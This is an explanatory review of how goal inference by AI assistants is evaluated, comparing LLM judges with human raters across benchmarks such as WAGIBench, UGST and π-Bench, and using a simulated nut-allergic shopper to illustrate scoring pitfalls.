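# Evaluating goal inference with LLM judges and human raters: agreement, bias and the risks of model-based evaluation

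## What goal inference is and what can be scored

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person or agent is trying to achieve from what they say or do. A shop assistant does this when a customer turns over packets of flour to read the small print. AI assistants have to do it too, because people rarely spell out everything they want. The evidence may be a conversation, a series of taps on a phone screen, or video. For example, in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave models footage and sound from smart glasses and asked them to name what the wearer would want help with. Goal tracking extends the task over time by keeping the inferred goals current as the person adds, changes, meets or drops them.

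Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chat assistants, now do much of the scoring in evaluations. A researcher prompts one model, called an LLM judge, to grade another model's work. Human raters usually score a small sample of the same cases as a check. How far researchers can trust the judge's scores depends on decisions they make before scoring, above all what the judge scores and what counts as the right answer.

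### A shopper with a nut allergy

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, tested their goal-tracking system, GOOD, partly on simulated grocery shoppers. One of them, Zoe, is a busy marketing manager who wants ingredients for a cake. She is allergic to nuts and likes light, airy cakes that are not too sweet, and her favourite is lemon drizzle. A language model plays Zoe from a written profile that the assistant never sees, and it is instructed not to reveal her preferences quickly. The assistant may know at first only that she wants to bake, and learn about the lemon and the allergy later if it asks or Zoe mentions them.

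At each turn the assistant has to weigh several possible goals against what Zoe has just said. An earlier version of the work, by Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, expresses this as Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(g_i \mid u) = \frac{\Pr(g_i)\,\Pr(u \mid g_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Pr(g_j)\,\Pr(u \mid g_j)}$$

Here $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the candidate goals, $g_i$ is the one being considered, and $u$ is what the user said. Suppose the assistant thinks lemon cake and chocolate cake are equally likely, and Zoe asks for something fresh-tasting. If someone who wants lemon cake is four times as likely to say that as someone who wants chocolate, the probability of lemon rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The sum includes only the goals already on the list, so if no candidate mentions nuts, nothing Zoe says can make a nut-free cake more probable until the assistant adds a candidate that mentions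 them.

This is why tracking Zoe's goals is harder than ticking off a list. The tracker in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) starts with a known user goal and turns it into a complete list of task objectives. After each exchange, it gives each objective a status, such as in progress, completed or failed, and it is instructed not to add new ones. *OnGoal* (2025), a tool for people who write with a chatbot, infers goals from the conversation, merges similar ones and checks each reply against them. An assistant serving Zoe also has to infer her goals as the conversation goes on, so somebody has to judge whether each goal it adds was a reasonable thing to conclude.

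### Three things to score

An evaluator can score the stated goal, which is what the assistant would write down as Zoe's aim, such as "ingredients for a lemon drizzle cake, no nuts". An evaluator can also score the updates by checking whether each addition or removal was justified by the conversation up to that point. A third option is to ignore the assistant's beliefs and score the delivered result, here the cart.

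An assistant can easily fill a good cart from a wrong guess. Suppose it records that Zoe dislikes nuts, when she is actually allergic to them. It buys lemons, flour and eggs and leaves out the almonds, so the cart suits her. But tomorrow it would buy a cake mix that may contain traces of hazelnut, which is fine for someone who dislikes nuts but dangerous for Zoe, and today's cart doesn't reveal this. An assistant can also record the allergy correctly and then pick a frosting made with almond extract, because the shop's search tool returned it as the closest match for "frosting".

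Scores for the updates can differ from scores for the final goal and the cart. If Zoe never mentions the allergy and the assistant never asks, every update may follow sensibly from the transcript while the final goal lacks the most important item. Or the assistant may note the allergy, lose it when the talk turns to icing, and restore it after Zoe complains. The final goal and the cart are then both correct, but Zoe had to mention the allergy twice because an update dropped it.

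Some benchmarks now score these things separately. Ma and colleagues give one score to goal updates and another to the final cart. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, distinguishes understanding the intention behind a user's past actions, predicting the next intention, and executing it. Models without fine-tuning mostly did worse at understanding than at prediction, while fine-tuned models did better at understanding, so neither score would have been a good substitute for the other.

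*π-Bench* (2026) provides the clearest measured case of good work without good inference. It contains 100 office-style tasks in which the opening request leaves out some of the user's requirements. Its proactivity score is the share of these hidden requirements that the assistant either met unprompted or drew out with a pointed question. Its completeness score is the share of items on a checklist that the finished work satisfies. An assistant can infer very little and still finish well, because the simulated user supplies any hidden requirement it misses. On the tasks of a simulated researcher, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 29.0% for proactivity and 66.9% for completeness. On a pharmacist's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for proactivity (82.8%) than for completeness (68.6%). The two scores count different items, so the size of a gap between them means little in itself. But averages over all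 the tasks would have hidden the pattern. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 67.0% for proactivity and 65.6% for completeness, so the two scores appear to measure the same ability.

Even a score for the result alone can mislead, depending on the rubric (the written criteria and scale that a judge or rater uses). For Zoe's cart, Ma and colleagues give 40% of the weight to eight essential ingredients, 20% to having at least one useful addition such as salt, 10% to having at least one extra such as berries, and 30% to the absence of forbidden items. A single forbidden item cuts the score for that last component from 10 to 3. A cart with all the essentials, salt, berries and a bag of almonds, a forbidden item that could put Zoe in hospital, earns 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10. A safe cart with only the eight essentials earns 7.

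### Who decides what the user wanted

An evaluator needs a reference goal, the description treated as correct, to judge whether an inferred goal is right or wrong. This reference can come from an assignment, the user, or onlookers.

Assigning the goal in advance is the most convenient method. Zoe's profile does this for a simulated user. Veerabadran and colleagues did it with 348 people, who wore the glasses and acted out scripts that each had a goal, such as looking up whether an item is recyclable. The researchers acknowledge that a recorded scene may fit more than one sensible goal. Simulated users don't always follow the goal they are given. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models playing users failed to keep to parts of their assigned goals at rates of 10 to 40%. In the conversations they read by hand,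 the most common fault was forgetting or confusing part of the goal, such as asking to return two items when the instruction was to return one and exchange the other.

Those were mostly small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Their failures are still hard to notice. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke simulated users in ten ways, including swapping the goal, deleting constraints and telling the user to approve defective work. None of the four existing evaluation methods they tried caught more than six of the ten. A simulated user who stays on script can also mislead. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in τ-bench, a common test of tool-using agents, has no way to decline its goal, whereas a real Zoe might lose patience and order a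 cake from a bakery.

A user's own report of their goal is an inadequate standard for scoring when the user has not yet made up their mind. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people who were imagining shopping for a sweater about ten features, such as neckline and material. All of them needed examples or an explanation before they could answer about at least one feature. They could then state a preference 85% of the time when they had asked for examples and 75% of the time when they had asked for explanations. A report taken at the start is therefore incomplete, and one taken at the end describes preferences that the assistant helped to form. In the paper's benchmark, which models users of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when given complete preferences. When the user was still working out their preferences, the user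 and model together chose correctly 27.6% of the time after five turns.

Outside observers can also supply the standard by reading the transcript or watching the video and deciding what the person wanted. Because they all work from the same partial evidence, they may agree with each other and still be wrong about the person. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), human and LLM annotators' emotion labels differed widely from those the writers gave their own posts, with a Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.45 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Goals are usually easier to see in a conversation than feelings, so this result shows the risk but isn't a good estimate of how often observers misjudge goals.

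The verdict can depend on the standard chosen. In the conversation where the allergy never comes up, the assistant buys almond flour. It fails when judged against Zoe's profile, but observers who see only the transcript may well pass it, because nothing Zoe said ruled out almonds. The disagreement is over whether an assistant buying food for a stranger should ask about allergies, which more careful scoring cannot settle.

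### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge gets all its information about a case from its prompt. The prompt typically contains a rubric, the material to score and sometimes a reference goal, and the judge returns a score and a written explanation. In one version of the cart test, Ma and colleagues gave the judge Zoe's profile and the list of items, told it to be strict about allergies, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 10, a list of problems and the reasoning. The judge could detect almonds in the cart, but without the conversation it could not determine whether an almond-free cart came from understanding or luck. For goal updates, the judge received the profile, the whole transcript and a record of every goal added or removed. This is enough to assess the updates, but it risks hindsight bias, because a judge given the allergy in advance may penalize the assistant for missing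 it before Zoe gave any hint.

Judging comes in three basic formats, which evaluators can combine. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set them out early on.

- **Scoring one output.** The judge sees a single cart or goal and gives it a mark. This needs one call per output, so it is cheap. Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between two outputs, and that the marks are likely to drift if the judge model changes.
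- **Comparing two.** The judge sees two carts and names the better one or declares a tie. Small differences are easier to catch this way, but n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 assistants need 6 comparisons per shopper and 40 need 780. The winner may also be unacceptable, if both carts contain nuts.
- **Matching against a reference.** The judge sees the output beside an answer treated as correct. Veerabadran and colleagues gave theirs the predicted goal, the scripted goal and the cues written into the script, and had it return 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline or 0 for irrelevant, with its reasoning.

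A reference answer can help a judge a great deal when there is one right answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of mathematics, it accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials. That number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem itself and its solution was included in the prompt as a reference. Goals are harder to score this way because the same goal can be described in different words. A judge given the reference "lemon drizzle cake, no nuts" still has to decide whether "a light citrus sponge, allergy-safe" matches it, and a strict reading would fail a good inference.

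### Why models took over from people

Before LLM judges, researchers who wanted to score free text could count the words an answer shared with a reference or pay people to read it. Word counts are nearly useless here because "lemon cake with nuts" and "lemon cake without nuts" differ by only one word. People do much better, but they are slow and cost money. Live studies are especially hard to scale, so many researchers who build recommendation chatbots have crowd workers or LLMs rate saved transcripts instead (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*).

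The study by Zheng and colleagues did much to make LLM judges a respectable substitute for human raters. They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions, then had GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 also worked at a scale no human panel could match and gave reasons for its choices. *FairJudge* (2026) traces the development from this study to models trained specifically for judging and judges that follow an explicit rubric.

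GPT-4 is long out of date, and current judges are far more capable. The task in that study was also easier than goal inference, whichever model was the judge. The judge and the raters saw the full question and only had to say which answer they preferred. They didn't have to work out an unstated aim, so their agreement is weak evidence that a judge can tell whether an assistant understood Zoe.

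## Scoring one inferred goal against a reference

An inferred goal can differ from the reference in more than wording. Suppose the reference goal for Zoe is "buy ingredients for a lemon drizzle cake without nuts". "Buy ingredients for a cake" is true of her but too vague to shop from. "Buy unwaxed lemons, caster sugar and self-raising flour" is more specific than what she asked for. She might well want to "find a lemon drizzle recipe", but the reference doesn't mention it. A judge needs a rule for each of these cases, and the same predictions can score very differently under different rules.

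### A test for sameness

An influential rule comes from *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments run in 2024. They used recordings of people doing tasks on websites and Android phones, each a series of screenshots with the user's action marked. Other researchers had made the recordings to train agents that turn a task into actions. Berkovitch and colleagues instead showed a model the actions and asked it to infer the task.

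To compare the model's answer with the original task, they ask whether one *satisfies* the other. Task A satisfies task B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. If $T(A)$ is the set of reasonable action sequences that complete A, then

$$A \text{ satisfies } B \iff T(A) \subseteq T(B), \qquad A \text{ matches } B \iff T(A) = T(B).$$

Two goals are a partial match when achieving one always achieves the other, but not the reverse. For example, anyone who buys a ticket for the earliest train to Edinburgh has bought a train ticket to Edinburgh, but someone who buys a train ticket to Edinburgh may have chosen a later train.

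This handles differences in wording as long as the judge knows the app. On a furniture site that labels its 10-to-12-seat tables as large, a search for a large dining table matches a search for one that seats 10 to 12. On another site, the two may differ. So the human annotators and the judge both received the recording along with the two descriptions.

Goals that differ in level of detail are harder to score. By the definition above, reserving a Chevrolet Colorado satisfies "reserve a truck". But under the written instructions for human annotators, usually neither task satisfies the other, because the stock changes and the user may not have known which trucks the site had. The judge's prompt, by contrast, allows a specific task to satisfy a more general one. It also includes a rule, missing from the human instructions, to treat "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable.

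Three of the researchers applied the human instructions to 50 recordings from each dataset. Their average Cohen's kappa for satisfaction was 0.77 on the web and 0.86 on Android. Kappa between the GPT-4o judge and the human evaluation was only 0.48. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but some of that gap may exist because the human raters and the judge followed different rules about detail, which a better model wouldn't fix.

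The systems' measured performance also depended on the scorer. Human raters found that Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the original task on 58% of web recordings and 57% of Android ones, while GPT-4o put the figures at 54% and 36%. The samples differed because people removed faulty recordings before scoring by hand (17% of the Android ones), whereas GPT-4o scored the full test sets. Still, someone who saw only GPT-4o's scores would conclude that Android was much harder for Gemini than the web.

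Some recordings don't contain enough information to identify the user's goal. Berkovitch and colleagues had two people who were new to the data write down the goal behind 50 web recordings and 50 Android recordings. Their descriptions matched the original task 80% of the time on the web and 76% on Android. On Android, they matched each other 94% of the time, so the two people often agreed on a goal that wasn't quite the user's. In a typical case, the task was "turn WiFi on", but the WiFi was already on and the recording shows only a visit to the settings page. Someone watching it would reasonably write "show WiFi settings". In a web example, a user had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and the only such truck was also the cheapest. Both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

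A score near 80% on these datasets is therefore about what a careful person gets. A system that scores much higher may have learned which tasks the datasets tend to include and how they are worded, which is of little use to phone users.

### Counting facts

Matching whole goals is harsh on long ones. A flight booking may include a destination, a date, a cabin class and a price limit, and a prediction with one wrong detail fails just as badly as a prediction about hotels. Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, a follow-up from the same Google group, instead break each description into atomic facts, the smallest separate claims in it, and compare the two lists in both directions:

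$$P = \frac{\text{predicted facts found in the reference}}{\text{all predicted facts}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference facts found in the prediction}}{\text{all reference facts}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision ($P$) falls when the system adds details that aren't in the reference goal, and recall ($R$) falls when it omits details that are. $F_1$ combines the two. Caduri and colleagues report that their method correlates better with human judgments than existing metrics do.

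Partial credit counts every fact equally, even when some matter far more than others. Zoe's reference goal has three facts: she wants cake ingredients, the cake is a lemon drizzle, and it has no nuts. "Ingredients for a lemon drizzle cake" contains two of them and nothing false, so $P = 1$, $R = 2/3$ and $F_1 = 0.8$. "Ingredients for a nut-free cake" also scores 0.8, although it leaves out only her favourite flavour, while the first answer leaves out her allergy. The satisfaction test doesn't separate them either, since both are partial matches. An evaluator who wants the allergy to count for more has to mark it as essential before scoring.

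Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) used this scoring in *Small Models, Big Results* to compare ways of inferring goals with models small enough to run on a phone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the splitting and matching, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 across repeated runs. The researchers also reviewed 20 examples by hand to see where their best system went wrong, and attributed one error to the evaluation.

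The references were a bigger problem than the judge. In AndroidControl, one of the two datasets, each reference is the task that the recorded person set out to do, and nobody had checked that the recording reflects it. For example, if someone is asked to delete all emails from a certain sender but finds none, a viewer couldn't tell that they meant to delete anything. So Cohen and colleagues had experts write goals for 100 of the recordings and scored the systems against both sets of references.

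| System | $F_1$ against dataset labels | $F_1$ against expert-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, step-by-step prompt | 0.580 | 0.652 |
| Small model, fine-tuned on whole recordings | 0.565 | 0.590 |
| Small model, summarizing each screen first, then fine-tuned | 0.596 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step prompt | 0.635 | 0.724 |

The screen-by-screen method scored 0.016 higher than the plain prompt when judged against the dataset labels, which is no more than the judge's variation between runs. The difference rose to 0.049 when the expert goals were the reference. The model fine-tuned on whole recordings gained least from the change of reference, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it was trained on the noisy labels.

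They read the higher scores as a sign that the dataset labels had made the systems look worse than they were, which is probably right for the email case. But the experts were also onlookers, working from the recordings as the models did. Part of the improvement may come from replacing "what this person set out to do" with "what a viewer can see this person doing", which is easier to infer. The expert goals are the better reference for testing whether a system can describe activity on a screen, but a test of whether it understands the user needs the cases they leave out, where the screen is misleading.

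### Cheaper measures of similarity

Some researchers still score goals without a judge. *Act2Intention*, the benchmark for phone agents, uses two automatic measures. BLEU-4 counts the runs of up to four words that the prediction shares with the reference. For the other measure, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

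This is a pity, because the references in its test set are unusually good. Phone owners wrote them, typing a short statement of what they were doing when they switched apps. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmark's training data, its BLEU-4 score for understanding intentions rose from 1.4 to 49.8, and its cosine similarity from 0.11 to 0.47. The model clearly learned more than wording, since it also improved from 6% to 97% at finding where one intention ends and the next begins. But it will also have learned how the dataset words an intention, and neither BLEU-4 nor cosine similarity shows how much of the rise comes from that alone.

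*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) compared measures like these with expert judgments. The texts were longer than goal descriptions and included teachers' and models' comments on pupils' mathematical reasoning, and feedback on school essays. Because people find it hard to put a number on how similar two ideas are, the researchers showed experienced teachers three comments on the same piece of work and asked which was most different in substance. They collected 640 such choices for mathematics and 458 for essays, then gave 36 automatic methods the same task. For methods that only produce similarity scores, they converted the scores into a probability for each of the three comments.

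They measured the gap between a method's probabilities $q$ and the experts' choices $p$ with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

| Method | Mathematics | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Giving each comment a one-in-three chance | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
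| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On mathematics, word overlap and embeddings did no better than guessing, probably in part because of writing style. Nam and colleagues rewrote two comments that had scored as very dissimilar, making them more formal but keeping the content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by 5% or less. Two comments are thin evidence, but one would expect this failure from a measure that can't be instructed to ignore style.

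On mathematics, the GPT-4.1 judge matched the experts' majority choice on 70.6% of the triplets that experts found easy and 44.1% of those they found difficult, compared with 33% for guessing. Nam and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge is useful for triage, such as picking out unusual comments for a person to read, but can't replace expert review.

However, the mathematics figures may be a little unfair to the judges. An even guess gets a distance of $\sqrt{1-1/\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.650$ when the experts all choose the same comment, and a smaller distance when they disagree. Its average distance over all the mathematics triplets was 0.650, with no spread. So no triplet had a split vote, most likely because only one expert judged each. A judge that picked a comment another expert might have chosen got no credit, and this would hurt most on the difficult triplets.

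Goal descriptions are shorter and more concrete than a teacher's comments, so they should be easier to compare. The cases that matter are still those where the two goals are similar, because goals as different as "buy a cake" and "book a flight" can be told apart without a judge.

### When more than one goal would be right

Scoring against a single reference means assuming that the evidence points to a single goal, and often it doesn't. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this assumption can do. They used AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches for which annotators had listed the possible readings and the answer to each. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" could refer to the singer on the recording (Merry Clayton) or on the tour (Lisa Fischer). More than half of the questions are ambiguous, with about three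 readings each on average.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.1% of the time when the judge compared its answers with one randomly chosen reading, and 75.6% of the time when the judge accepted any listed reading. The lower figure estimates how often a direct answer serves the person who asked, and the higher one estimates how often it correctly answers something they could have meant. The lower figure seems the fairer test for an assistant that can ask a question first, but an assistant that has to guess from one sentence can't be blamed for the difference.

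The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told to treat the reference as authoritative. Baan and colleagues checked 30 of its verdicts by hand and found one mistake. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the chosen interpretation was who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model under test replied that the boy and girl in the story have no names. The judge passed this answer, relying on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

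This was an error by the rules of the test, but the judge's decision seems reasonable because the answer was correct for the more obvious reading and made clear which reading it addressed. In goal inference, a judge that departs from the reference in this way will favour the most natural interpretation. A weak assistant would probably guess the same interpretation, so these errors would tend to favour assistants that don't look beyond the obvious. With only one error in 30, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

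Even a list of readings may leave out one that only the searcher had in mind. The annotators built theirs from what they found on Wikipedia and had no access to the people who had typed the searches.

### What WAGIBench scores

Veerabadran and colleagues faced the same problem with smart glasses, where a thirty-second clip may suggest several useful things to do. Their benchmark, WAGIBench, has 3,477 recordings (29 hours) based on 165 scripts. In one script, where the goal is to look up whether an item is recyclable, the wearer puts one object in the recycling bin and holds up another. Three reviewers watched each recording, and about 80% passed the checks.

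Each recording comes with four kinds of evidence: video, sound, a "digital context" and a "longitudinal context". The digital context consists of calendars, messages and other app contents, all written by a language model. The longitudinal context describes up to five earlier recordings of the same person and what they asked for each time. Often only the video is relevant. The digital context contains a relevant clue in 856 recordings, and the longitudinal context does in 535.

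The judge gives each predicted action a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0 based on whether it would be useful to the person in the video. The judge's prompt presents the reference as one action known to be sensible, not as the only possible answer. This test is much looser than the one Berkovitch and colleagues used. If the reference is "buy the ingredients", the prediction "find a lemon drizzle recipe" could earn full marks here but would fail under their test.

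A loose test makes sense for glasses that make suggestions, since the wearer can accept any good one. But it becomes hard to predict what the judge will count as useful. In one bedtime scene, the reference goal was to play white noise, and the judge gave full marks to a 15-minute relaxation exercise. In another, the wearer was in a cluttered garage and had a history of playing music while tidying. The judge gave 0 to "ways to declutter and organize a home", although the researchers call the prediction relevant in their commentary and fault it only for missing the music.

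### What the judge should see

Veerabadran and colleagues chose the judge's inputs by comparing several versions of the judge with human raters. Seven models each predicted a goal for every recording in a subset. The raters watched the videos and scored the predicted goals on the same three-point scale, without seeing the reference or the script. No version of the judge received the video. Each received the reference goal, cues from the script (such as "looks at empty box" of some ingredient), a description of the video generated by other models, or some combination of these.

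The researchers then checked whether the judge ranked each pair of goals for the same recording in the same order as the raters, counting ties. They also tried two methods without a judge. One measured embedding similarity between the prediction and the reference. The other matched the prediction to the nearest of four multiple-choice options and passed it if that option was the reference.

| Scorer | Agreement with human raters |
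|---|---|
| Judge with reference goal and script cues | 76.8% |
| Nearest multiple-choice option | 67.8% |
| Judge with generated video description | 63.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 59.5% |
| Another human rater | 75.2% |

The ranking of the methods is believable, and the gaps are wide. The script author's intent helped the judge far more than a description of the footage did, perhaps because the descriptions miss the small detail that reveals the goal. Embeddings did badly, as they did in the study by Nam and colleagues.

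### Can this judge replace people?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that it can, because its agreement with the raters is indistinguishable from another human's, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

The human check covered 586 recordings, about a sixth of the benchmark, and they were the clearest ones. Each needed near-perfect agreement among its reviewers on which part of the video mattered and on details such as which item the wearer was holding. The researchers also left out every recording that depended on digital or longitudinal context, because raters struggled to read that much material on screen. So the check did not test the judge on those recordings, which include all the cases where the right goal depends on knowing the person's habits.

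Comparing pairs also tests only the order of the marks. If the raters gave two goals 1 and 0.5, and the judge gave them 0.5 and 0, that would count as complete agreement, although the judge's average is half a point lower. This matters because the benchmark's headline result, that the best model produces relevant goals only 55% of the time, is an average of the marks themselves. That result is also ambiguous, because an average of 0.55 could mean that 55% of the goals were very relevant and the rest useless, or that 10% were very relevant and the rest borderline.

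The researchers also counted agreement generously. They used two raters as the standard and dropped the 2.3% of pairs that those raters ranked in opposite orders. If the judge tied two goals, it was counted right whenever either rater had tied them. With only three marks available, ties are likely to be common, so even a judge that gave every goal the same mark would have been counted right fairly often. The third rater's 75.2% was calculated the same way, so the comparison between judge and human is fair, but neither figure means much by itself.

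In WAGIBench, the raters watched the video without seeing the reference, while the judge received the reference instead of the video. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, three experts labelled 100 agent runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each expert received exactly what the judge had received, including its prompts, so a disagreement means they interpreted the same evidence differently. In WAGIBench, a disagreement could also mean that the rater missed something the script mentions, or that the video doesn't show it.

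The unequal design does answer a practical question, which is whether a judge with the answer key can stand in for a person who watches the footage. It apparently can when the task is to rank models on clear, scripted audiovisual scenes. But the answer key comes from the script, and footage of people going about their day has no script, so it comes with no cues or reference goal. When the judge was given only a video description instead, it agreed with people 63.0% of the time. That figure is the closest to what a developer could expect when scoring suggestions made to real wearers, at least with judges and video descriptions of that generation.

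### Choosing a goal and producing one

WAGIBench also has a multiple-choice version, which needs no judge. The model chooses between the reference goal and three wrong ones taken from other recordings. Each recording appears twice, once with wrong options that resemble the reference and once with options that don't. The results differ greatly from those for open generation, where the model writes the goal itself.

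| Model | Multiple choice | Open generation (mean judge score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 87.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 71.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 43.1% | 32.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice and has no equivalent in open generation, so the drop from 88% to 55% does not measure how much harder open generation is. The changes in the models' ranking are more informative. GPT-4.1 and the large Qwen model are level on multiple choice but five points apart when they have to write the goal. The small Qwen model beats Llama by 28 points on multiple choice but loses to it by 7 in open generation.

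Llama could take only one frame of each video while the other models took 32, so its scores are weak evidence of how good it is. But it had one frame in both tests, so this limit doesn't by itself explain why the order reversed. A likelier explanation is that seeing the options makes the goal easier to identify. A model that would never have thought of checking the recycling rules can still recognize that option as the best of four, especially if the others are about guided meditation and a film star. An assistant has to come up with the goal without options, so the open test is closer to real use, even though its scores depend on a judge.

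Multiple choice avoids the judge's errors but enforces the problematic single right answer even more strictly. In one recording, the wearer is drawing a vase. The reference goal is to search for images of vases and flowers, and one of the options counted as wrong, taken from another recording, is to search for drawing tutorials. Every human rater chose the tutorials and scored zero, while three-quarters of the models' answers matched the reference.

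## Scoring goals that change during a conversation

A single video clip or screen recording gives the judge one goal to check, but in a conversation the goals keep changing. Zoe might ask for cake ingredients, mention her allergy three messages later, drop the frosting when she sees the price and then ask whether the shop delivers on Sundays. To score how well an assistant kept up, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a separate goal, when each goal changed, and how much to penalize a mistake in the middle if everything is right by the end. Researchers have made these decisions differently, so the same conversation can pass under one method and fail under another.

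### A status for each part of the goal

Mehri and colleagues developed User Goal State Tracking (UGST) to measure how often simulated users stray from their assigned goals. It scores the user's side of the conversation, but an evaluator could apply the same tracking to an assistant.

GPT-4o first splits the written goal into components of five kinds. For Zoe, these might be a profile fact (she is allergic to nuts), a rule of behaviour (she doesn't reveal her preferences quickly), a task objective (buy cake ingredients), a requirement for that objective (no almonds) and a preference (a light sponge). On 30 goals that the researchers also split by hand, GPT-4o found 95.6% of the components, and 98.0% of those it listed were correct.

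The simulated user then talks to an assistant for up to ten turns, each with one user message and one reply. After every turn, a judge (Qwen 2.5 72B) reads the conversation so far and updates each component's status separately. Each category's score is the share of its components that end with a successful status.

Profile facts and rules start as "aligned" and switch permanently to "misaligned" the first time the user acts against them. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user expresses them. Objectives and requirements start as "incomplete" and can move to "attempted" and then to "complete". An attempt counts as a success, so a user doesn't lose marks when the assistant fails or the booking system has no suitable hotel.

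Under this scheme, only the statuses change, and the goal stays as written. Mehri and colleagues did write changes of mind into some of the 150 booking tasks they created as a harder test. In one example, the user wants a cheap swimming pool but has to look for a moderately priced one in the west of the city if the cheap one turns out to be in the east. Scripting the change is sensible because the evaluator then knows the right goal at every point. But people also change their minds for reasons nobody planned. If Zoe's written goal included frosting and she dropped it because of the price, UGST would probably record that she failed to pursue a requirement.

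### Errors that can't be undone

A permanent mark suits a rule of behaviour, because a user who was supposed to keep her address private can't take it back. It also makes the judge's mistakes permanent. Suppose a user never breaks a certain rule, and the judge wrongly reports a breach in a fraction $f$ of turns. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge has marked the faultless user as misaligned by turn $n$ is

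$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.03$ and $n = 10$, the probability is $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$. A judge that is right on 97% of turns therefore fails about 26% of the users who did nothing wrong. Mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A judge that misapplies a rule will tend to repeat the mistake with the same user, which lowers this share. If it wrongly flagged every turn for some users and none for the rest, the share would be 3%.

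If the judge misses a breach, it will probably not catch it later, because it is told to focus on the latest turn. For profile facts, Mehri and colleagues also tell the judge to lean towards "aligned" unless it finds a clear contradiction or an obvious missed opportunity. This is reasonable when false alarms are permanent, but it makes the judge miss more real lapses.

For objectives, requirements and preferences, errors build up in the opposite direction. These components start as failures, and one mistaken "complete" is enough to make one a success, because Mehri and colleagues describe no way to reverse it. The same error rate would therefore push scores for rules down and scores for objectives up. The published scores fit this pattern. The table shows them for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the best averages of the simulators that used only a prompt. Airline and retail are the two halves of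 τ-bench, and the last column is the harder set of booking tasks.

| Component | Starting status | Human agreement with the judge | Airline score | Retail score | Booking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile fact | Aligned | 91.7% | 97.4% | 91.7% | 72.0% |
| Rule of behaviour | Aligned | 72.7% | 65.6% | 46.1% | 31.0% |
| Task objective | Incomplete | 91.1% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Requirement | Incomplete | 81.3% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
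| Preference | Misaligned | 88.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.2% |

Much of the gap is probably real. A user has to follow a rule in every turn but only needs to complete an objective once, so real lapses add up over a conversation, just as false alarms do. The final scores don't separate real lapses from false alarms.

Ten graduate-level annotators tracked goals by hand in 30 conversations, producing 300 goal states. Agreement is how often the annotators and the judge gave a component the same status. It was 85.7% overall but only 72.7% for rules of behaviour, the category in which the simulators also score worst.

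Mehri and colleagues conclude that LLMs can do this tracking reliably. That seems fair for objectives, but for rules the judge and the humans disagreed on more than one status in four. The researchers don't report whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient, which makes a big difference. If the rate of disagreement were the same in the retail tests, Llama's 46% should have been anywhere from about 19%, if every disagreement was a missed breach, to about 73%, if every one was a false alarm. The 300 goal states also come from only 30 conversations, so one misread rule can show up many times.

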